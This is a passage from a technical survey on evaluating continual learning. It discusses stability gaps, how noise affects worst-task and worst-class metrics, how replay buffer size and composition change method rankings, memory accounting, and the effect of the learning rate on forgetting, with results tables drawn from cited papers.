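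The new task can be introduced gradually. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) increases the weight of new examples linearly over a fixed number of updates and phases out the old task in a similar way. The resulting drop was substantially smaller than with an abrupt switch. Giving each task its own parameters avoids the drop entirely, but has the drawback described in the first section.

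Language models can show the same pattern when developers continue pre-training them on new text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports an extreme case in models learning a new language, and notes that lost performance sometimes never returns. According to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), little theory yet explains the drop in this setting.

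*Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) divides each drop in accuracy by the accuracy just before the task change, to compare gaps between tasks with different starting accuracies. A fall from 80% to 40% then counts the same as one from 20% to 10%. Like relative forgetting, this measure can give a good score to a model that has learned little, so it should be reported with accuracy.

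### What frequent testing costs

Testing after every update can take more compute than the training itself. On Split-MiniImagenet, it requires about 200 times as many tests as testing once per task. The test set also grows with each task, reaching 10,000 images by the last one, while each update trains on 256.

Smaller test sets require less computation but add noise. On Split MNIST, De Lange and colleagues obtained a min-ACC of 72.3% with all the test examples, 73.0% with 1,000 per task and 69.4% with 100. The lower value with 100 examples is consistent with noise, though the difference is no larger than the spread across seeds. Using 1,000 training examples instead of test examples gave 72.6%, so training data may give a reasonable estimate when an experimenter can't spare data for testing. A second computer can also test saved copies of the model while training continues.

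Pusch and colleagues tested every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps of each task and every 250 steps after that. This schedule puts most of the tests where a stability gap is likely to appear, and is probably the best compromise for most experiments, though it could miss a brief drop late in a task.

### Noise and the order of averaging

A measured minimum is biased downward because it selects unlucky results as well as bad ones. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of ten tasks, and each task has 1,000 test examples. The standard deviation of each measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or 1.26 percentage points. The lowest of ten independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The expected minimum is therefore 80 − 1.54 × 1.26, or about 78%, even though the true accuracy on every task is 80%. With only 100 test examples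 per task, the expected minimum is about 74%. The mean of the ten results has no such bias.

This bias differs between methods. If a method has a true accuracy of 60% on one task and 80% on the other nine, the weak task almost always has the lowest result, and the measured minimum is close to 60% on average. The measured difference between this method and a method with all ten tasks at 80% is about 18 points, although the true difference is 20.

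Noise also affects minima over time. Repeated tests usually reuse the same examples, so an unlucky test set affects them all similarly. But the network's accuracy also fluctuates between updates, so more tests make a low reading more likely. In reinforcement learning, each test may also use new episodes, which adds variation. A fair comparison of min-ACC between methods therefore needs the same number of test examples as well as the same interval between tests.

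With several seeds, the result also depends on whether the experimenter averages before or after taking the minimum. Suppose a method scores 90% and 50% on two tasks with one seed, and 50% and 90% with another. Averaging each task over the seeds gives 70% for both, so the minimum of the means is 70%. But each trained model has a task at 50%, so the mean of the minima is 50%.

The mean of the minima is never higher than the minimum of the means, because within each seed the minimum is no higher than the accuracy on any task. The mean of the minima estimates accuracy on the worst task in a single trained model, which is usually what a user needs to know. The minimum of the means is low only if accuracy on the same task tends to be low across runs. Both are useful, but "worst-task accuracy over five seeds" could refer to either.

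### Similar scores in language-model fine-tuning

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, on three tasks in turn: classifying news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and extracting information into a structured format. Each task had 32 updates and 64 test questions. Two seeds set the order of the new examples and the choice of stored ones.

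Two of the methods restrict the small matrices that LoRA trains. CLoRA penalises changes along a fixed set of random directions, while OPLoRA keeps changes out of the main directions of the original weight matrices. The table gives final accuracies in percent. The last two columns are calculated from the results of each seed:

| Method | News | Sentiment | ACC | Minimum of means | Mean of minima |
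|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 55.5 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 55.5 | 49.2 |
| EWC | 53.9 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 53.9 | 49.2 |
| CLoRA | 50.0 | 91.4 | 80.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| OPLoRA | 74.2 | 70.3 | 81.3 | 70.3 | 57.8 |
| GEM, adapted to this model | 68.8 | 77.3 | 82.0 | 68.8 | 63.3 |
| Replay, 10% old examples | 81.3 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 81.3 | 81.3 |

All the methods scored at least 98% on the last task. CLoRA and OPLoRA had almost the same ACC but protected different old tasks. CLoRA lost 33 points on news and only 2 on sentiment, while OPLoRA lost 12 on news and 23 on sentiment. Only replay kept nearly all of its accuracy on both tasks. OPLoRA's updates stayed almost perfectly out of the protected directions, so its losses were not due to a faulty implementation. But those directions came from the model's original weights, and protecting them didn't protect the tasks the model learned later.

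The two seeds also gave very different results. With OPLoRA, the model answered 32 of the 64 sentiment questions correctly in one run and 58 in the other. With CLoRA, it answered 48 news questions correctly in one run and 16 in the other. More runs might change which task each method appears to protect and how the methods rank. CLoRA is 5.5 points below sequential fine-tuning on the minimum of the means but 0.8 points above it on the mean of the minima.

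Another experiment in the same paper shows that two methods can reach the same final score but differ widely in accuracy during training. Ma and colleagues taught the model to label sentiment with letter codes, and tracked its accuracy on 23 older questions that it had answered correctly before training. They compared replay with a method that adjusts each gradient to avoid raising the loss on old examples. After 128 updates, both methods scored 97.83% on the old questions, averaged over eight seeds. But after 16 updates, the gradient method had fallen to 29.89%, while replay scored 91.30%. After 64 updates, the gradient method was still at 36.96%, while replay scored 95.11%.

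Even these averages understate the drop, because the runs reached their lowest points at different times. Averaging each run's lowest result over the seeds gives 12.5% for the gradient method and 88.0% for replay. The true lows may be lower, since Ma and colleagues tested the old questions at only five points after training began. Each of the 23 questions is worth more than four percentage points, so the exact values matter less than the size of the gap. The tie at the end also depended on the choice of questions. On two other sets of 60 questions, with stricter scoring, the gradient method finished at 54.58% and replay at 73.96%.

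### The worst class

A task's accuracy is itself an average over its classes, so even worst-task accuracy can hide a class that the model almost never recognises. Konaté, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Toward industrial use of continual learning*, were concerned with factory inspection, where a model that misses one kind of defect lets those defects through no matter how good its average is. They proposed Minimal Incremental Class Accuracy (MICA), the accuracy on the worst class seen so far:

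MICA(t) = min꜀ r(t,c), over all classes c in tasks 1 to t

Here r(t,c) is the accuracy on class c after task t. For a single score, they multiply the mean of MICA over all T stages by one minus its range:

WAMICA = (1 − (MICAₘₐₓ − MICAₘᵢₙ)) × (1/T) Σₜ MICA(t), for t = 1 to T

They compared three methods on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, and on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, split into five. Dynamically Expandable Representation adds a new feature network for each task. Weight Aligning corrects the final layer's bias towards new classes. GDumb, a deliberately simple baseline, trains a network only on a balanced set of stored examples. With 20 stored examples per class, the results over three runs were, in percent:

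| Method | CIFAR-100, average accuracy | CIFAR-100, WAMICA | CIFAR-10, average accuracy | CIFAR-10, WAMICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDumb | 32.7 | 6.5 | 46.1 | 17.4 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 66.8 | 6.3 | 67.3 | 3.0 |
| Weight Aligning | 60.7 | 6.9 | 73.4 | 6.5 |

On CIFAR-100, Dynamically Expandable Representation has twice GDumb's average accuracy but a slightly lower WAMICA. On CIFAR-10, GDumb has by far the best WAMICA and the worst average accuracy.

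However, WAMICA penalises a wide range of MICA values, so a method can score higher while being worse at every stage. Suppose one method has MICA values of 80%, 30% and 10% over three tasks, and another has 20%, 15% and 9%. The first has a WAMICA of 12% and the second 13%. Early values tend to be higher in class-incremental learning, so WAMICA penalises a good start. The MICA curve is safer to compare. Konaté and colleagues plotted it too, and on CIFAR-100 the two stronger methods fell to about GDumb's level as the number of tasks grew.

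Worst-class accuracy is also noisier than worst-task accuracy. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images for each of its 100 classes, so a model with a true accuracy of exactly 80% on every class would have an expected worst-class accuracy of about 70%.

Storing the same number of examples for each class doesn't make a model forget every class equally. In *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026) measured relative forgetting for each old class across 1,200 training stages on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs in 200 classes. They varied the class order, the number of classes per stage and the number of stored examples, but always stored equal numbers per class.

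The gap between the most and least forgotten classes averaged 0.55 to 0.71, depending on the dataset and stage. If the least forgotten class had lost 10% of its original accuracy, the most forgotten would typically have lost 65 to 81%. Comparing only the two extremes exaggerates the effect of noise, so the researchers also compared the more forgotten half of the classes with the less forgotten half. The average gap was still 0.25 to 0.28.

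Noise can't explain all of this, because Tamajo and colleagues could predict which classes the model would forget most. They measured how far the gradient on a class's stored examples differed from the gradient on its full training set, and how much that difference worked against the class. The rank correlation between this measure and later forgetting was 0.86 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 to 0.68 on Tiny-ImageNet. This suggests that a few stored examples represent some classes much worse than others, though the correlation doesn't prove that this causes the forgetting.

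### When a brief drop matters

A temporary drop matters most when people rely on the model while it is learning. If a robot or an inspection system updates itself during operation, every intermediate version is in use, and a failure that lasts 50 updates can do damage before the model recovers. De Lange and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the incoming data could introduce abrupt changes to lower performance. A safety requirement that covers every task at all times needs the minimum accuracy over tasks and time. Worst-task accuracy ignores earlier moments and min-ACC averages over tasks, so neither is strict enough.

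Many developers can train a copy of the model offline and replace the old version only after the new one passes its tests. A temporary drop in accuracy during training then harms no users, so a low min-ACC is not a good reason to reject a method that produces a better final model. The final accuracy on the worst task or class still matters because users will encounter it.

Hess and colleagues argue that the stability gap may be harmful even when only the final model counts, because relearning old tasks takes computation and some of the lost accuracy may never return. They tried to reduce the gap by combining replay with the gradient projection used in GEM, but found no clear and consistent benefit. Their argument is plausible, but this experiment doesn't show that a smaller gap leads to a better final model.

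Accuracy during training also matters if training may stop early. In the experiment with letter codes, stopping halfway, after 64 updates, would have left a model with 37% accuracy on the old questions under the gradient method and 95% under replay, although the two methods were equal at the end.

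## How the size of the replay buffer changes the result

Replay did well in most of the comparisons so far, but its score depends on how many old examples it can store. For example, GEM's improvement on CIFAR-100 in the first section came entirely from a larger buffer. Buffer size also doesn't fully describe a replay setup, because two experiments with 2,000 stored examples can fill the buffer in different ways and show its contents to the network at very different rates.

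### Filling the buffer

Reservoir sampling fills a buffer without using task boundaries. The first M examples fill the buffer's M slots. For each later example, the nth overall, the algorithm draws a random whole number from 1 to n. If the number is M or less, the new example replaces the one in that slot. Otherwise, the algorithm discards it. The new example therefore enters with probability M/n, and each example already in the buffer stays with probability 1 − 1/n. As a result, every example seen so far has the same chance, M/n, of being in the buffer.

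A buffer filled by reservoir sampling holds tasks in roughly the same proportions as the training data, including any imbalance between them. In *H2C*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network on eight traffic scenarios in sequence to predict vehicle positions. The smallest scenario had 3,400 of the 252,704 training examples and the largest had 81,640, so a reservoir of 500 would hold about 7 examples from the smallest and 160 from the largest. Lin and colleagues suspect that this kind of imbalance hurt Dark Experience Replay, which uses reservoir sampling. After three scenarios, its miss rate had risen by 38 percentage points on the first and by 13 on the second, which had twice as many examples. But the first scenario was an intersection and the next two were roundabouts, so training on the third may have interfered less with the second than with the first.

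Class-balanced storage divides the buffer's M slots equally among the C classes seen so far. When new classes arrive, each class's share shrinks and the algorithm removes the surplus examples of old classes. With 200 slots and 100 classes, each class ends up with two examples. Reservoir sampling also stores two per class on average if the classes are equal in size, but each class has a chance of about (1 − 1/100)²⁰⁰, or 13%, of having none, so about 13 of the 100 classes would have nothing to replay.

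Dividing the buffer equally among tasks matters most when the buffer is small. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (Merlin, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2022) compared equal shares on Split MNIST with a rule that gave each task three times as many slots as the one before it. With 100 slots, accuracy was 82.4% with equal shares and 73.6% with the unequal rule, which left only two or three examples of the first task in the buffer during the fifth task. With 5,000 slots, the gap was less than two percentage points.

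Other methods choose which examples to keep. iCaRL selects examples whose average features lie close to the average for their class, while Gradient-based Sample Selection (GSS) selects examples whose gradients differ from one another.

A reported buffer size may refer to the whole buffer or to each task's share of it. *Geometry of Forgetting* (Kazanskii, 2026) stores a fixed number of examples per task. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, a size of 400 means the buffer holds 400 examples while the network learns the second task and 1,600 while it learns the fifth.

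### Mixing old examples with new ones

Most replay methods draw the stored examples for each training step separately from the new ones. The replay ratio is the number of stored examples per new example in a step. Kazanskii used a ratio of up to 2 and also doubled the weight of the replay loss.

If each of T steps replays r examples from a full buffer of M examples, each stored example appears rT/M times on average. Replaying 32 examples per step for 5,000 steps gives 160,000 replays in total, so each example appears about 800 times if the buffer holds 200 examples and about 31 times if it holds 5,120. The amount of computation is the same for both buffer sizes.

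Some experimenters instead pool the buffer with the new task's data and draw every batch from it. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) does this on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes. During the last task, the pool contains 5,000 new images and the stored images of 90 old classes. With 20 stored images per class, 74% of an average batch is new. With 400 per class, only 12% is new, and one pass over the pool takes six times as many steps. A larger buffer therefore reduces the share of new examples and increases the amount of training, as well as adding variety, which is its only effect when the replay ratio is fixed.

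### From memorising the buffer to joint training

A network that sees the same 200 examples 800 times each can memorise them. Its loss on the buffer is then close to zero, and so is the replay gradient, even if accuracy on other examples of the old tasks is still falling. Comparing accuracy on the stored examples with accuracy on the old test sets can reveal this. Tamajo and colleagues' results suggest that a small buffer may also represent some classes badly from the start.

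At the other extreme, training with a large buffer approaches joint training. Erden (2026), in *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, trained networks on a stream of 1,000 handwritten digits, which arrived in blocks of five images of the same digit. One method, DER++, is a variant of Dark Experience Replay that trains on stored labels as well as stored outputs. With a buffer of 80 images, it replayed sixteen stored images for every new one, so about 94% of each update was old data. It reached 91% accuracy, while the same kind of network trained on all 1,000 images in mixed order reached about 90%.

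Erden argues that the only way to compare buffers across datasets is as a share of the data. Erden's buffer holds 80 of 1,000 images, or 8%, which is near the top of the range in the original Dark Experience Replay experiments, where buffers of 200, 500 and 5,120 images held 0.4%, 1% and 10% of Split CIFAR-10. But it has only 8 images per class, fewer than the other three, which have 20, 50 and 512. The share of the data indicates how close training is to joint training, while the number per class indicates how much of each class's variety the buffer can hold.

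### Rankings that change with size

Erden compared DER++ with a system that models each digit from the shape of its outline and stores no images. With the digits arriving in a regular cycle, the outline system scored 87.4% over ten seeds, while DER++ scored 79.7% with 8 stored images and 91.1% with 80. The same reversal occurred in all five orders of presentation that Erden tried. In the regular cycle, none of six settings of DER++ beat the outline system with 8 images, but all six did with 80. Simple experience replay overtook the outline system between 50 and 80 images, though its lead at 80 was under one point and came from three seeds.

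Cho and colleagues compared eight methods on CIFAR-100. FOSTER and MEMO, like Dynamically Expandable Representation, enlarge the network as they learn. BiC, like Weight Aligning, corrects the final layer's bias. Weight Space Consolidation is Cho and colleagues' own method. These are the final average accuracies in percent over five seeds, by the number of stored images per class:

| Method | 20 | 80 | 200 | 400 |
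|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTER | 66.2 | 67.7 | 73.5 | 77.3 |
| MEMO | 62.0 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 75.6 |
| Dynamically Expandable Representation | 64.0 | 70.1 | 74.6 | 75.6 |
| Weight Aligning | 61.3 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| BiC | 53.7 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 72.5 |
| iCaRL | 50.0 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| Experience replay | 48.6 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| Weight Space Consolidation | 52.2 | 66.9 | 74.5 | 77.7 |

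A different method wins at each of the four buffer sizes, but three of the four winning margins are smaller than the standard errors, so the exact winner means little at those sizes. Other changes are clear. For example, BiC leads experience replay by 5.0 points with 20 images per class and trails it by 3.2 with 400, and no standard error in either comparison exceeds 1.1. BiC probably loses its lead because the problem it corrects has nearly disappeared at 400 images per class. Each new class has 500 training images, which is 25 times as many as an old class has in the smallest buffer but only 1.25 times as many as in the largest.

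The gap between the best and worst methods also shrinks, from 17.6 points to 5.2. The choice of method would look much more important in a paper that tests only a buffer of 20 images per class than in one that tests only a buffer of 400 per class.

Lin and colleagues found another reversal in their traffic experiments. This table gives the average increase in prediction error on earlier scenarios, in metres, by buffer size. Lower values are better, and each is a mean over ten runs:

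| Method | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GSS | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| H2C | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

A-GEM is a version of GEM that needs less computation because it uses a single constraint for all old tasks. H2C, Lin and colleagues' method, fills half its buffer with varied examples and half with randomly chosen ones. It performs best at every buffer size, though its lead over A-GEM is within the noise at the first three. GSS goes from worst to second best, and its change from trailing Dark Experience Replay to beating it is much larger than the noise. With 4,000 examples, however, the difference between GSS and A-GEM is too small to tell which is better.

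The results for Dark Experience Replay hardly change with buffer size. Imbalance between scenarios can't explain this by itself, because a reservoir eight times as large holds about eight times as many examples of every scenario, including the smallest.

How methods compare at a given buffer size also depends on the dataset. On Split CIFAR-10, Merlin and colleagues found that iCaRL with 200 stored examples matched experience replay with 800. On CORe50, which contains images of everyday objects, experience replay was better with both small and large buffers. The amount of replay a model needs varies even between pairs of tasks within a dataset. In *Neural Succession*, Dipu, Shamil and Chowdhury (2026) trained networks on every ordered pair of the five Split CIFAR-10 tasks. By their criterion, 325 or fewer stored examples were enough to repair the forgetting in each of the 20 pairs, and each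 stored example tended to help more when the original forgetting was worse.

### The case for large buffers

Many benchmarks allow only 20 stored images per class, about 4% of CIFAR-100. Cho and colleagues consider this unrealistic because storage is much cheaper than computation. They cite Amazon's 2024 prices, which were less than $25 a month to store a terabyte and more than $30 an hour to rent a machine with eight A100 GPUs. At that storage price, keeping all of CIFAR-100's training images, about 154 megabytes uncompressed, would cost less than a cent a month.

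Cho and colleagues argue that with ample memory, the main difficulty shifts from forgetting old tasks to learning new ones. If the network already fits the old examples, their gradient is small, and the average gradient over a batch is roughly the new examples' gradient multiplied by their share of the batch. When that share is 12%, the new task has little influence on each update. They also point out that the old and new gradients become more alike as the buffer grows, but this would make the updates smaller only if the old gradient were also smaller than the new one.

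Reported accuracy on new tasks generally falls as the replay buffer grows. In class-incremental learning, this drop is ambiguous because a network with a small buffer tends to assign too many images to the new classes, which raises its accuracy on them. A larger buffer removes some of this artificial advantage.

A comparison with retraining is more convincing. Cho and colleagues trained one network continually and another from scratch at each task, with the same stored images available to both. Their accuracies in percent, by the number of stored images per class, were:

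| Training | 20 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued from the old network | 48.6 | 66.1 | 71.6 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| Restarted from scratch | 46.2 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 76.0 | 78.9 |

Starting from the old network helps when the buffer holds up to 200 images per class, but with 300 or more it lowers the score by about three points compared with restarting. Forgetting can't explain this gap, because the restarted network has no earlier learning to preserve and still does better.

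Weight Space Consolidation tries to avoid this problem without restarting. After a short period of training on a new task, it moves the 80% of parameters with the weakest gradient signal halfway back to their old values, then averages the network's weights over the rest of training. It scored 76.0% with 300 images per class and 77.7% with 400, closing most of the gap. With 20 per class it scored only 52.2%, far behind the methods designed for small buffers.

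The argument applies when storage cost is the reason for a small buffer. Privacy rules may forbid keeping old data even when storage is cheap, and results with small buffers are then the relevant ones.

### A larger buffer that didn't help

Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CL2GEC*, trained language models to correct the grammar of Chinese academic writing in ten disciplines, one after another. They kept 2%, 5% or 10% of the earlier training data for replay. Each discipline had 800 training sentences, so these buffers held only 16, 40 or 80 sentences per discipline. The table gives the correction score F₀.₅, which combines precision and recall and gives precision more weight:

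| Model and order of disciplines | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, random order | 30.02 | 31.13 | 29.92 |
| Qwen2.5, sorted by similarity | 30.12 | 26.90 | 29.13 |
| Llama 3, random order | 23.71 | 23.70 | 22.06 |
| Llama 3, sorted by similarity | 24.62 | 22.17 | 20.62 |

In random order, Qwen2.5 scores highest with the 5% buffer and loses 1.21 points when the buffer doubles to 10%. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger buffers may add redundant or noisy examples that interfere with learning the current task.

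Noise between runs could also explain the peak. Each random-order score is a mean over five orders, but the paper doesn't report the spread. If the standard deviation across orders is s and the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two means is about 0.63s. The drop is then 1.9 standard errors if s is 1 point, and less than one if s is 2 points. A peak in the middle is weak evidence by itself, because if all three sizes were equally good, the middle one would still score highest a third of the time.

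In the sorted order, the 5% buffer is the worst of the three, which is another reason for doubt. The Llama 3 results are better evidence against larger buffers, since the score drops in both orders when the buffer grows from 5% to 10%. Even so, it is hard to tell a real decline from chance without the spread of scores.

This benchmark also causes little forgetting for replay to prevent. In random order, sequential fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 gave a backward transfer of only −0.40 points and a correction score of 29.91, almost the same as replay with the 2% or 10% buffer. The results show that a larger buffer need not help when there is little forgetting, but they provide little evidence about cases where forgetting is severe.

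### Counting memory

Methods that store the same number of examples can use different amounts of memory. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it takes 3,072 bytes uncompressed. Dark Experience Replay also stores the model's outputs for each image, one number per class. At four bytes per number, this adds 40 bytes (about 1%) with 10 classes and 400 bytes (13%) with 100 classes.

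Kazanskii's method keeps old representations stable by saving a reference vector of internal features for every stored image. On CIFAR-10 this vector has 512 numbers, or 2,048 bytes, which makes each stored example two thirds larger. Ordinary replay could store 667 examples per task in the memory this method uses for 400.

Copies of the network also take up memory. ResNet-32, a small image classifier often used on CIFAR-100, has about 463,500 parameters. At four bytes each, they take 1.85 megabytes, as much memory as 603 of the dataset's images. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (Zhou et al., 2022) makes this comparison in its title. Learning without Forgetting needs one such copy during training. EWC stores no examples, but its old parameter values and importance estimates take as much memory as about 1,200 images.

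In the CIFAR-100 results above, Dynamically Expandable Representation beats experience replay by 15 points when both store 20 images per class. But it ends with ten feature networks instead of one, and by this conversion the nine extra networks take up as much memory as about 5,430 images, or 54 per class. Its total memory is therefore close to that of experience replay with 74 images per class. Experience replay with 80 images per class scored 63.8%, almost the same as Dynamically Expandable Representation's 64.0% with 20.

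FOSTER keeps more of its advantage. It only doubles the size of the network, which is equivalent to storing about six more images per class. Its 66.2% with 20 images per class is still above experience replay's score with 80, but it takes four to five times as long to train.

For language models, by contrast, keeping a separate copy of the model for each task takes far more memory than a buffer of text. A model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, enough to store about 14 million texts of 1,000 characters in a one-byte encoding. Storing outputs can also take a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the full output for a single token takes 600 kilobytes at four bytes per number.

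Some memory is needed only during training. A frozen copy of the model used for distillation can be deleted once the task is finished, but stored examples and task-specific networks must be kept. Peak memory during training and permanent memory between tasks are therefore separate figures.

### What to report with a buffer size

The ranking of methods can reverse as the buffer size changes, so results at a single size are a weak basis for choosing a method. A curve of accuracy against buffer size, from a few examples per class to a large share of the old data, lets readers compare methods at the amount of memory they have. The area under the curve can summarise it in one number, but this depends on the range of sizes and on whether the memory axis is linear or logarithmic.

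Papers should report the replay buffer's size in examples per class as well as in total. Merlin and colleagues concluded that storing 1% of the training set is usually enough for reasonable results. That is 50 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only 5 on CIFAR-100. They also note that benchmarks with more classes need larger buffers.

The unit of buffer size also needs to be clear. Lin and colleagues describe their buffer sizes as 500 to 4,000 "batches" in one place, but their percentages match 500 to 4,000 individual examples. With eight examples per batch, the two readings differ by a factor of eight.

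The replay ratio and the number of training steps affect how often the network sees each stored example. If they change with buffer size, a curve of results against buffer size reflects their effects as well as the effect of size.

A paper should also state whether the experimenter retuned other settings at each buffer size. Kazanskii retuned the strength of the penalty that keeps representations stable. On Split MNIST, the best strength tested was 0.3 with 20 examples per task and 1.0 with 80. The baseline had no such penalty, so only the new method benefited from this retuning. Cho and colleagues tuned their language-model experiments with a 20% buffer and used the same settings for all larger buffers. Tuning at one size takes less compute and treats every method the same way, but a method may then do badly with a large buffer only because its settings suit a smaller one.

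A complete description can be short, as in this example: "We used a class-balanced buffer of 2,000 CIFAR-100 images, 20 per class. The images took up 6.1 megabytes and the stored outputs 0.8 megabytes. We trained for 5,000 steps per task, with 32 stored and 32 new images per step, and retuned the learning rate and replay weight at each buffer size."

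## How the learning rate changes the result

The learning rate affects how much a network forgets, even without a replay buffer, because it determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Two methods can therefore differ greatly in forgetting at one learning rate and hardly at all at another.

### Distance and curvature

Since the gradient of the old loss is close to zero when its task ends, a small later change d in the parameters raises that loss by approximately

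½ dᵀHd

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, and its largest eigenvalue, h, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The old loss rises by at most ½h‖d‖². Moving twice as far in the same direction causes about four times as much forgetting.

A network with a single parameter w shows the role of the learning rate. Suppose the old loss is w²/2, the new loss is (w − 1)²/2, and training on the new task starts at w = 0. Each gradient step at rate α covers a fraction α of the remaining distance to 1, so after n steps w = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ:

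| Learning rate | Steps | w | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.096 | 0.005 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 105 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

After ten steps, the run at the lower rate has forgotten almost nothing, but it has learned little, as the new loss has fallen only a little from its initial 0.5. It needs 105 steps to reach the point that the run at the higher rate reaches in ten. With unlimited steps, both runs reach w = 1, where the old loss is 0.5. A reported learning rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps.

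If the rate changes during training, the sum of the rates over all steps is a rough guide to the distance. Many experimenters raise the rate from zero during a short warm-up and then lower it back to zero along a cosine curve. The average rate is then half the peak, so a peak of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is comparable to a constant rate of 10⁻⁵.

### Where deep networks differ

In the one-parameter example, the learning rate affects only the speed of training. Two runs that reach the same new loss without overshooting have the same w, and so the same old loss. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) found that this doesn't hold for language models. They fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters on conversations, using a range of constant rates, and tracked their scores on six tests of general ability. At the same training loss, the models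 trained at higher rates scored lower on these tests, so the rate also affected which solution the network reached.

Rofin and colleagues offer an explanation based on single steps. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the change in the model's internal features but less than doubles the improvement in the loss, so large steps cause more change for the same improvement. This can't be the whole explanation, because the one-parameter example has the same property but shows no difference at equal loss. Large steps probably also move a deep network in directions that small steps avoid.

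*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained models with six million parameters on English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Lower learning rates caused less forgetting, but with diminishing returns. At low enough rates, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting, as in the one-parameter example. Mixing English text into the fine-tuning allowed a high rate without much forgetting, so the best rate may be much higher for a replay method than for sequential fine-tuning.

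Forgetting also depends on the curvature that earlier training left behind. In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020), Mirzadeh and colleagues noted that a high learning rate tends to lead to flatter solutions, which are harder to damage later, but also moves the network further from its old solutions. They adjusted the decay of the learning rate, the batch size and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With these changes, sequential fine-tuning outperformed EWC, A-GEM and experience replay on sequences of 20 tasks. The experiment changed several settings together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate, but it showed how much a comparison can depend on the baseline's settings.

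Marek and colleagues found that language models forgot least when pre-trained at a high learning rate and fine-tuned at a low one. Rofin and colleagues found that the curvature of the loss rises when developers lower the rate late in pre-training, and that the models then forget more if fine-tuned at a high rate. A fine-tuning rate that causes little forgetting in one model may therefore cause more in another.

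### A sweep with a fixed number of steps

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to classify the stance of Chinese texts. They used 64 steps at each of five rates and tested the model on four other tasks before and after. Changes are in percentage points, averaged over two seeds. The last column is the percentage of initially correct answers on the other tasks that remained correct:

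| Learning rate | New task | Other tasks, mean | Other tasks, worst | Answers retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | +12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 97.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | +3.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 94.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | +10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 89.6 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 82.2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 32.9 |

Raising the learning rate steadily increases forgetting but does not steadily improve learning. At 10⁻⁵, the model got worse at both the new task and the old ones, so this was a training failure rather than a trade-off between learning and retention. The dip at 3 × 10⁻⁷ is probably noise, because the two runs differed by about ten points (standard error 5.1). The lowest rate was best in every column, so an even lower one might have been better.

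In another experiment in the same paper, Qwen3-4B gained about 28 points on the same task at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, so these results don't show that the rate is bad in general.

### Comparisons that shrink or reverse

Several recent papers compare supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, with methods that train the model on its own answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Supervised fine-tuning needed a high learning rate to learn the new task well. At a lower rate, it didn't learn the task as well, even with more epochs.

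Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated four of these comparisons with three seeds each. They then ran supervised fine-tuning again with a lower rate and a smaller batch. The new tasks were MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. In each cell, the first number is the gain on the new task and the second is the average change on five other tasks, in percentage points:

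| Model and new task | Fine-tuning, original settings | Fine-tuning, lower rate and smaller batch | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

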